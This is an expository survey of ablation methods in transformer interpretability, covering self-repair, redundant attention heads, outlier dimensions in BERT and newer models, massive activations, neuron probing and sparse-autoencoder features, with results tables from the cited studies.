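The circuit uses induction heads to locate a repeated name rather than to predict the next word, the role they were named for. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of whichever name they attend to, so removing their direct contribution increases the model's preference for "Mary". Wang and colleagues suspect that these heads, which they call negative name movers, keep the model from being overconfident.

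They then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over prompts that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they traced the output again, they found other heads supplying the name. They labelled the eight most influential backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subject of each clause.

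The circuit was still incomplete after the backups were added. It reproduced 87% of the logit difference by itself, but a systematic search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 compared with the original logit difference of 3.56. Other heads outside the circuit must therefore be able to contribute when enough of its members are missing.

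### How much does a model repair itself?

Measuring this compensation requires two numbers for each head. The direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit of the correct token. The total effect is how much the logit changes when a researcher removes the head and lets all later parts recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

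$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the direct effect.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect of removing an attention layer was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though removing an early layer might also be expected to damage later parts that use its output. The study tested a 32-layer Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". It removed whole attention layers by substituting outputs from other prompts. Later parts compensated most for the removal of middle layers, restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

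At layer 23, the direct effect of the removed layer accounted for 92% of the variation in the size of the compensation. This means the size of the compensation was largely predictable from the direct effect, not that the compensation restored 92% of the loss.

The compensation took two forms. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before, as layer 20 did after the removal of layer 18. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In other cases, late feed-forward blocks that normally reduce the logit of the favoured token reduced it less. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation was of this second kind.

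The two forms change how a small ablation effect should be interpreted. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes that response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which is the head's net contribution in the intact model. If a backup head compensates for the removal instead, the removed head may have been contributing the full 1.0, and the ablation understates its contribution.

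Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the model learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without it. They conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a model by itself and so reward robustness.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and tested the models on the broad text they had trained on, instead of prompts about facts. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. For some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. An improvement after an ablation therefore doesn't prove that the head was directly suppressing the right answer.

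Part of the repair came from an unexpected place, the normalisation before the output. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, and LayerNorm then scales up everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, and no later head or neuron reacts,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

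For example, suppose that the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of this, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Rescaling alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They regard this as a rough guide, and it is probably too high because they counted negative values as zero. For one head they examined closely, zero ablation shrank the residual stream on every token they measured, while resample ablation shrank it on 91% of tokens. This is another reason to avoid zero ablation.

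Individual neurons also helped compensate for disabled heads. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the most helpful of the last layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But in a smaller model, Rushing and Nanda found that the most helpful neurons varied from token to token, and none was among the top ten for more than 16% of tokens. A list of "repair neurons" from one prompt would therefore be of little use for another.

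Rushing and Nanda think models compensate for ablated heads because several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Without that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. This fits the name movers, most of which sit in earlier layers than their backups. When the researchers gave backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names. On more general text, the backups sometimes move names without any ablation. However, Rushing and Nanda informally observed that previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired.

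### Four heads, one at a time and together

Heads can also be redundant without any of them changing when another is disabled, just as an OR gate stays on as long as one input is on. A small model that has to look up a code word is a clear example. Heads that fetch a detail from earlier in the text are often called retrieval heads, and Wu and colleagues studied them in 2024 in models that read long texts.

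In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories. Some of the texts stated a secret code and later asked for it. To find the heads responsible, Xu measured the number of independent directions in which each head's output varied between examples at the moment of answering. In four of the 16 heads in the first layer, this number jumped from about 2 to over 20 as the model learned the task. At the question, these heads gave 14% to 27% of their attention to the place where the code had appeared, while no other head in the layer gave more than about 6%.

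The table shows what happened when Xu zeroed heads in the fully trained model. The loss on ordinary stories indicates how much each removal damaged the model's general performance.

| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy on the code | Loss on ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.71 |
| Head 3 | 0.83 | 1.71 |
| Head 6 | 0.81 | 1.74 |
| Head 14 | 0.77 | 1.72 |
| Head 15 | 0.60 | 1.73 |
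| All four of these | 0.15 | 1.82 |
| Four other heads | 0.85 | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads | 0.13 | 3.96 |

Removing the four heads together lowered accuracy by 0.69, nearly twice the total of 0.37 from removing them separately. Someone who tested only single heads would have noticed head 15 and probably dismissed head 3. Removing the group of four other heads did about the same general damage without affecting the code, so the loss of accuracy isn't just the effect of removing any four heads.

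Xu trained the same architecture six times from different random starting points, and the measure selected a different set of heads each time. In one of the other runs, it selected four heads in the last two layers, and removing them lowered accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27. But removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of the first layer from that model lowered accuracy to 0.25. Xu concludes that both models use those four first-layer heads. However, head numbers are arbitrary from one run to the next, and Xu doesn't report the effect of removing a random group of first-layer heads from the second model, so removing any four heads in that layer might have had a similar effect. In either case, the measure missed heads at least as important as those it found.

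### Removing a whole community

Xu could remove a group because the measure had suggested one. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, derives groups from a model's weights without running it on any text. One head can pass information to a later one only if it writes along directions in the residual stream that the later head reads. If $W$ is the matrix through which a head writes and $R$ the matrix through which another reads, the strength of the connection is

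$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Linking the heads with unusually strong connections gives a network, and a standard clustering algorithm divides it into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's clearest induction heads.

To test such communities, Wang gave six models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured copying by how much lower the loss was on the second block. In GPT-2 small, the average loss fell from 12.61 to 0.21. The table shows what share of this drop disappeared when Wang replaced heads' outputs with their averages. Each random group has as many heads as the community. One kind also matches the community's number of heads in each layer, while the other is drawn only from heads outside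 the community, regardless of layer.

| Model | Five clearest induction heads | Whole community | Heads in community | Random, same layers | Random, outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% | 30 of 144 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% | 47 of 384 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% | 184 of 720 | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 101.3% | 32 of 144 | 97.1% | 63.5% |
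| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 86.2% | 25 of 144 | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% | 443 of 1,024 | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 small and medium provide the best evidence. Their communities are fairly small, and removing them eliminates over 90% of the copying, while removing random groups of the same size has little effect. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five clearest induction heads raised the loss on the copied block only from 0.20 to 0.62, so the model could still copy fairly well. So even testing five heads together can miss most of what a model uses.

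The other rows need more caution. Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the copied block worse than the first, a sign of general damage. In GPT-Neo, removing random groups did nearly as much harm as removing the community, and Wang does not count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads, so it hardly narrows down where copying happens. It also takes up more than half of many layers, which left too few other heads to form a random group with the same number of heads per layer and no overlap. Of the 443 heads in the random group used, 222 belonged to the community, so the figure of 90.5% doesn't count against the community. Removing 443 of the 581 heads outside the community destroyed only 2.9% of the copying. The community therefore seems to contain the heads that matter for copying, but probably also many that don't.

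Wang also removed parts of the GPT-2 small community separately. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, connects more strongly than any other head to the keys of the five induction heads. Removing it alone reduced copying by only 1.9%, and removing the other 24 members while keeping it reduced copying by 13.5%. Removing all 25 reduced copying by 72.9%, although the five induction heads were still in place. Some of the 24 can probably also provide the induction heads with information about which token came before, so the model loses this information only when all of its sources are removed. The experiment doesn't show whether these heads were already providing it or started only after the ablation.

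Copying doesn't always involve so much redundancy. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, Xu found that removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, from only 16%. Xu's prompts contained a single repeated pair of tokens in a long stretch of filler, while Wang repeated a whole block. A model that can barely do a task probably has less redundancy for it.

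### What follows from a small effect

If removing a head changes almost nothing, the rest of the model can work without that head on the inputs tested and with the replacement used. That is enough for someone who wants to delete only that head, but it doesn't show that the head is inactive in the intact model or that several such heads could be removed at once. Removing Xu's head 3 alone lowers accuracy by one point, but removing a group that includes it lowers accuracy by 69 points.

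Measuring the direct effect as well helps narrow down why the total effect is small. A large direct effect with a small total effect means that later components are compensating, and the next step is to check whether another head contributes more or a feed-forward block subtracts less. If both effects are small, the head may be idle on this task, or, like head 4.11, it may be one of several that supply the same information to later heads. Only removing it together with the likely alternatives can distinguish these two cases.

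Wang and colleagues used a test of this kind to justify each head in their circuit. For each one, they looked for a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing the head too made a clear difference. Every head passed, some with an effect of only 1% of the original logit difference. Passing shows that a head can contribute, but not that it normally does. Searching many possible sets also tends to find one that makes a head look important, so the results need to be compared with those for random heads in the same layers.

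Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuits in general. A few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that removing them has a noticeable effect even after the model compensates, and researchers don't need the exact size of that effect to identify which heads belong in the circuit. This reasoning holds when repair is partial, as it was on average in their data. It fails when repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers, and for heads of middling importance, whose ranking can depend on how well the model compensates for each one. Michel and colleagues' finding that almost every head is dispensable by itself is therefore compatible with a model that uses most of its heads.

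## What happens when single hidden dimensions or neurons of BERT are disabled?

Disabling a single hidden dimension of BERT usually changes almost nothing, much like disabling a single attention head. Dimensions 308 and 381 are the two exceptions among BERT-base's 768. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva and colleagues showed that zeroing both seriously damages the model's performance, although neither represents a recognisable concept.

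### Two dimensions out of 768

Kovaleva and colleagues call these outlier dimensions and find them from the model's weights alone. A dimension is an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its scale and bias in the LayerNorm at the end of the layer both lie at least three standard deviations from that layer's mean. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. A third of the layers was enough for BERT-large, and two standard deviations were enough for RoBERTa, a BERT-style model with a revised training procedure.

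The researchers then set the outliers' scales and biases to zero in every layer, which changes 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters. The table gives the loss on masked words from Wikipedia.

| Model | Outliers | Intact | Most damaging outlier zeroed | All outliers zeroed | As many random dimensions zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
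| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 3.22 | 5.49 | 2.29 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 3.21 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the right word, and a loss of 4.53 to about 1%. The two outliers of BERT-base do more damage together than separately. Zeroing dimension 308 alone raises the loss by about 1.0 and zeroing 381 alone raises it by 0.14, but zeroing both raises it by 2.2. In RoBERTa, one dimension is enough to multiply the loss by 2.6. (The paper's text puts this at almost 4, which is the figure for both dimensions together.)

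In a passage praising the film *Ghostbusters* for its blend of comedy, action and horror, RoBERTa correctly filled in the masked word "action". With its two outlier dimensions zeroed, it chose "dinner" and garbled words that were not masked. It filled the gaps almost as well as the intact model when two random dimensions were zeroed instead.

Large weights alone don't explain the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest scales in BERT-base, wherever they occurred, along with the matching biases, the loss rose only to 2.74. Choosing the 24 largest biases instead raised it to 3.42, well below the 4.53 from disabling the outliers. The outliers differ in having extreme weights at the same position in layer after layer.

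The positions of the outlier dimensions depend on chance during training. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues report in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022) that two published copies of BERT-base have their outliers in different positions, and that a BERT trained from another random starting point has them at dimensions 218 and 674.

### Fine-tuned models

Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the outliers in copies of BERT-base they had fine-tuned for the GLUE tasks. Puccetti and colleagues repeated this with five fine-tuning runs per task. The table shows the change in score in points. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive.

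| Task | 308 zeroed | 381 zeroed | Both zeroed | Both zeroed, average of five runs | Both zeroed before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | −53.3 | −1.6 |
| CoLA | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −41.0 | −2.9 |
| MultiNLI | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | −26.1 | −1.4 |
| SST-2 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | −16.8 | −1.7 |
| QQP | −1.0 | −10.8 | −13.0 | −16.5 | −0.7 |
| QNLI | −1.9 | −7.3 | −12.2 | −16.9 | −2.3 |
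| RTE | −7.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 | −11.0 | −0.7 |
| MRPC | −10.5 | −4.6 | −8.6 | −29.2 | −1.1 |

Zeroing random pairs of dimensions changed no score by more than about one point, which supports the main result. The exact size of the drops is less certain, because the scores on STS-B and MRPC without the outliers varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points. The damaged models also keep some of their ability, with accuracy on MultiNLI falling to 56%, still well above guessing.

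The last column shows the results when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the two dimensions before fine-tuning. Scores fell by about 1.5 points on average, compared with over 20 when they zeroed the dimensions after fine-tuning. BERT can evidently learn these tasks without the two dimensions, so they can't be the only place where it stores what the tasks require. The fine-tuned model depends on them because the rest of it was trained with them present.

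### Is this comparable to removing a head?

Removing a head deletes one contribution in one layer, while zeroing a dimension in every LayerNorm erases that coordinate 12 times. Comparing these results with those for heads therefore doesn't show that 48 numbers matter more than a head with nearly 200,000 weights.

A fairer comparison would zero the dimension in only one layer. Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing the outliers in only the first or last layer had little effect, and that the loss grew as they included more layers. Puccetti and colleagues tested BERT-base layer by layer and found that disabling dimension 381 did the most damage in layers 4 to 6, while disabling dimension 308 did the most near the output.

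Setting the outlier dimensions to zero may also exaggerate the damage. Kovaleva and colleagues found unusually large values in these dimensions for up to 95% of tokens, so replacing the values with their mean (mean ablation) might do much less harm.

### Do the outliers track word frequency?

Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of a token's value in either outlier dimension correlates with how often the token occurs in BERT's training text. The correlations are much weaker for random dimensions. For dimension 381, the correlation is highest in layers 4 to 6, where removing the dimension also does the most damage. For dimension 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers, but removing the dimension does the most damage in the late ones.

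Without the outliers, BERT predicts common words too often and rare words too seldom. The vertical stripes over separators and punctuation also disappear from its attention maps in layer 10. Clark and colleagues proposed that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. If so, a head that can no longer do this might spread its attention over ordinary words and add information that isn't useful to later layers. Puccetti and colleagues also suspect that the loss of the stripes explains the lower scores, but they leave this to future work.

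A correlation doesn't show that word frequency causes the outliers, so the researchers trained three smaller BERT models on altered text. The table gives each model's accuracy on MultiNLI.

| Training text | Intact | Most damaging outlier zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many common words swapped for rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

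The third model supports the frequency account, since flattening the word frequencies left no outlier whose removal badly hurt performance. But swapping words also ruins many sentences, and this model was the worst of the three even before anything was disabled. The second model is harder to explain. Its text contained about a tenth as many separators, which should have weakened the outlier if very frequent tokens cause it, but the outlier became far more important. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier because it had only one. With a single training run per condition, the result could also be due to chance.

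Word frequency can't be the whole cause of outlier dimensions. Puccetti and colleagues found two in a vision transformer, which takes patches of images as input and has no vocabulary. Zeroing both lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a task with 100 kinds of object. They found no outliers in models of proteins and of audio, whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens.

### Outliers in newer models

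Outlier dimensions also occur in current generative models, where they can have the opposite effect on word choice. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% for at least half of the inputs, and found 4 to 38 outliers per model.

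In Pythia-12B, zeroing 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120 lowered next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random ones changed it by at most 0.1 points. With their outliers zeroed, most of the models predicted a wider range of words, including more rare ones. When the researchers kept only the 36 outliers and zeroed everything else, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 passages. These dimensions push the model towards common words, a sensible default when the context gives little information about the next word. In this case the critical dimensions do have a describable function, though it isn't tied to any topic or grammatical category.

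In BERT, removing the outliers made common words more likely. Macocco and colleagues point out that Puccetti's group studied a different kind of model and defined outliers differently. Not all generative models follow the pattern either. Two of the eight, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, lost less than half a point of accuracy without their outliers.

Massive activations are a related phenomenon, in which a few tokens have a huge value at one coordinate. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found up to four at a time in LLaMA2-7B. They occur at dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the first token and of the first full stop or line break, and the largest is around 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. Neither dimension is also an outlier in this model in the ordinary sense of being large for many tokens.

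In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) replaced massive activations with zeros or with their averages in a range of models. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
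| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The LLaMA models fail without these values but run normally when a fixed number replaces them, so they don't use the variation in the values. Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B hardly need the values at all, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models need them.

The constant seems to give heads a default target for attention, as the separator may do in BERT. Later layers normalise their input, which makes a vector with a few very large entries nearly the same whatever the token was. Many heads then attend to that vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether language modelling requires this arrangement. One form of extra normalisation reduced the largest activation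 from 3,818 to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0 instead of 10.1. The heads still attended to a default token. As with BERT's outliers, a model that developed massive activations during training may collapse if they are removed, while one trained under other conditions works well without them.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the massive activations of LLaMA-3.2-1B back to a single coordinate in the input of the second layer's feed-forward block. For the first token, this coordinate is about 8.8, while no other coordinate exceeds 2 in magnitude. Forcing it below −7.5 cut the first token's share of attention in the next layer from 89% to about 46%, but the share stayed near 89% at any value above −2.5. Zeroing the coordinate would therefore have made it look irrelevant. The first token also doesn't need the large value to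 keep its high share of attention. Other tokens have values between −0.8 and 1.0 at this coordinate without developing massive activations, so something else about the first token's vector must contribute.

Critical units can also compensate for each other's removal. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of units whose removal causes collapse, and in several models three were enough. They call these units neurons, but most appear to be coordinates of a feed-forward block's output. When asked for the capital of France, a 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one unit zeroed, 46% with two and 0.0005% with all three.

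*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), by Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, reports that zeroing a few previously identified weights multiplied the perplexity of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B by 3,663. It also reports that zeroing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect in five other models.

### Choosing dimensions by what they encode

These searches all began with extreme values or with damage, but researchers can also start from a concept, such as grammatical gender, and look for the dimensions that encode it. The usual method is to train a probe, rank the dimensions by how much the probe relies on them, and check the ranking by running the same probe on the few highest-ranked dimensions.

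Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this check doesn't distinguish a good ranking from a good probe. Their "neurons" are the 768 hidden dimensions of multilingual BERT. They took two existing probes, each with a ranking derived from it, and tested each probe with both rankings, reversed rankings and a random one, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these combinations, one of the probes did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its best ranking. The probe that assumes each dimension follows a bell curve was generally more accurate. But it was also better at learning random labels for words, so some of its accuracy comes from memorising the vocabulary.

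Antverg and Belinkov added a ranking that needs no probe. For each value $z$ of a property, such as masculine or feminine, let $q_j(z)$ be the average of dimension $j$ over all words with that value. The score of the dimension is

$$r_j=\sum_{z,z'}\lvert q_j(z)-q_j(z')\rvert,$$

which is large if the dimension differs a lot between masculine and feminine words.

Their second objection is that a dimension can encode a property without the model using it. To test this, they first zeroed the top-ranked dimensions in one layer. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, before the output changed. The errors that then appeared were mostly common words or stray punctuation. The choice of ranking made no clear difference.

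This seems to contradict *BERT Busters*, where zeroing three dimensions of the same multilingual model raised its loss from 1.93 to 6.92. A random set of 400 dimensions would include at least one of those three about 89% of the time. But Antverg and Belinkov zeroed dimensions in only one layer, and only for words that have the property in question. Redundancy also depends on the task as well as the model, and their task was much easier than predicting a masked word, because they left all words unmasked and the model only had to repeat a word it could see.

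They then moved the dimensions towards another value of the property instead of zeroing them:

$$h_j\;\leftarrow\;h_j+\alpha_j\big(q_j(z')-q_j(z)\big).$$

The factor $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked dimension to 0 for the lowest-ranked. A change counts as a success if the model outputs the same word with a different value of the property, such as "made" for "makes" when the property is tense. Moving the top 50 dimensions for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 49% of outputs in total and succeeded for 37% of words. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions changed 1% of outputs and never succeeded.

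The next table gives the ranges across English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender, each measured in three layers. The values are from the point where changing more dimensions stopped helping.

| Ranking | Successful changes | Dimensions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (no probe) | 25–46% | 30–80 |
| Linear probe | 23–51% | 50–150 |
| Bell-curve probe | 16–41% | 40–150 |

The Gaussian probe selected the most informative small sets of dimensions for probing, but of the rankings compared, its ranking was usually the least effective for choosing which dimensions to modify to change the model's output. The dimensions a probe can read information from therefore only partly overlap with those the model uses.

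One weakness of this experiment is that a factor of 8 moves the top dimension eight times as far as the typical gap between masculine and feminine words, to values that the model may never produce itself. The experiment shows that these dimensions can be used to steer gender, but not that BERT normally needs them for it. The zeroing test suggests that BERT doesn't, at least for repeating a word. Dozens of dimensions also had to change together, so no single one controls gender by itself.

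### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that particular neurons in BERT's feed-forward blocks store particular facts, and called these neurons "knowledge neurons". Qin and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which changing selected neurons or groups of neurons altered the facts a model produced.

Changing a fact through a neuron doesn't show that the neuron stores it, just as moving 50 dimensions to change a word's gender doesn't show that gender is located there. A later study by Liu and colleagues (2025), summarised by Subramanian and colleagues, also counts against a simple match between facts and neurons. It looked for the neurons behind whole relations between things and found that knowledge of a relation was spread over many neurons. Different relations shared some of these neurons, and disabling the neurons for one relation could affect others. Before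 calling a neuron specific to one fact, researchers therefore need to check whether disabling it also affects unrelated facts.

Disabling neurons can also understate how much they can affect a model. Qin and colleagues describe work by Gong and colleagues in which amplifying certain highly polysemantic neurons strongly steered a model's behaviour, but disabling them had only a modest effect.

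## Do learned features make better units to disable than neurons or heads?

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, disabling it tests all of them at once. Learned features are meant to represent one concept each. Results so far are mixed. Removing a learned feature often has an effect that fits its description, but the features depend on the autoencoder that produced them. In several comparisons, plain hidden dimensions or neurons do as well or better.

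### Five concepts in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by having concepts share dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in tiny networks. One network had to store five inputs of varying importance in two dimensions and then recover them, with a final function that replaced negative numbers with zero. When the inputs were often active together, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each input was rarely active, it stored all five in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

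Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, and directions two corners apart have one of −0.81. If only concept 1 is active, with strength 1, the readings for the five concepts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative numbers with zero correctly leaves 0.69 for concept 1 and zero for the others. But if concepts 1 and 3 are both active, each with strength 1, the same procedure gives 0.31 for concept 2, which is absent, and zero for the two that are present. A network can tolerate such errors only if they are rare.

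Suppose concept 1 lies along the first coordinate. The other four concepts also use that coordinate, with values of 0.31 or −0.81. Zeroing it erases concept 1 and makes concepts 2 and 3 point in the same direction as each other, and likewise concepts 4 and 5. Ablating a single coordinate cannot remove just one concept.

Something similar may happen in attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two signs of this. Several heads can share one job, and a single head can do more than one. Successor heads, for example, help a model continue "Monday" with "Tuesday" and "1" with "2", but also help it complete acronyms.

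Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic units don't prove that a model uses superposition. The success of sparse autoencoders doesn't prove it either, because they can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### Training a dictionary and removing one entry

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write them as

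$$f(x)=\sigma\!\left(W^{\text{enc}}x+b^{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat x=W^{\text{dec}}f(x)+b^{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ prevents negative activations and sets most of the list to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,S\big(f(x)\big).$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and $S$ penalises using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. The loss doesn't measure whether people can understand the features, but researchers hope that a sparse description will also be meaningful.

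Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and only about 35 to 44 features were active on a typical token. Replacing the real activations with the largest dictionary's reconstruction recovered 98% of the difference in loss between the intact model and one with those activations zeroed. The missing 2% isn't negligible, because zeroing the whole residual stream ruins the model and so makes that difference large.

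This is why a careful ablation leaves the reconstruction error in place. Take a vector with only three coordinates, $h=(2.0,\,1.5,\,-0.4)$, and ignore the constant terms. Suppose that two features are active:

- "dog", with activation 2 and direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), contributes (1.6, 1.2, 0).
- "ownership", with activation 0.5 and direction (0, 0.6, −0.8), contributes (0, 0.3, −0.4).

Together they reconstruct $h$ as (1.6, 1.5, −0.4), so the error is (0.4, 0, 0). Subtracting the "dog" contribution from $h$ gives (0.4, 0.3, −0.4). Passing on the edited reconstruction instead would give (0, 0.3, −0.4), which omits the error as well as the "dog" contribution. To remove the feature from a whole text, a researcher repeats the subtraction at every token where the feature is active.

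### Do learned features match the steps of a task?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares kinds of units directly. One half tests which units hold a particular variable, such as the carried one in 17 + 25. The test copies the chosen units' values from a run on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, into the run on 17 + 25. If the units hold the carried one and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

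The benchmark applies this test to several kinds of unit in the residual stream, including single hidden dimensions, features from published SAEs, and the whole vector. Mueller and colleagues selected hidden dimensions and SAE features in the same way, by training a mask to pick the units that made the swaps succeed most often.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, goes further and learns the directions themselves. It starts from $k$ random perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix $R$, and swaps only the part of the vector that lies along them:

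$$\tilde h=h_{\text{base}}+R^{\top}R\,\big(h_{\text{other}}-h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Training then adjusts $R$ so that the swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible. The method needs a hypothesis about the variable and examples of what changing it should do.

The table gives scores for Gemma-2-2B and then Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers and test sets. The colour questions have the form "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered answer choices. The last three rows concern facts the model has learned about a city.

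| Variable | DAS | Hidden dimensions | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions | 79 / 78 | 56 / 57 | 48 / 56 | 43 / 49 |
| Letter of the answer, colour questions | 95 / 90 | 89 / 85 | 76 / 74 | 62 / 74 |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 76 / 74 | 63 / 69 | 54 / 55 | 43 / 47 |
| Letter of the answer, science questions | 88 / 88 | 82 / 85 | 70 / 74 | 63 / 68 |
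| Carried one in addition | 31 / 52 | 33 / 52 | 32 / 41 | 30 / 35 |
| Continent | 75 / 69 | 63 / 64 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 52 |
| Country | 57 / 54 | 50 / 52 | 48 / 51 | 49 / 48 |
| Language | 63 / 60 | 53 / 57 | 52 / 48 | 46 / 48 |

SAE features scored below hidden dimensions in 14 of the 16 comparisons, tied in one and led by a single point in the other. If we compare only each method's best layer, SAE features lead in four comparisons and trail in 11. All methods did badly on the carried 1 in Gemma, perhaps because the model doesn't add by carrying.

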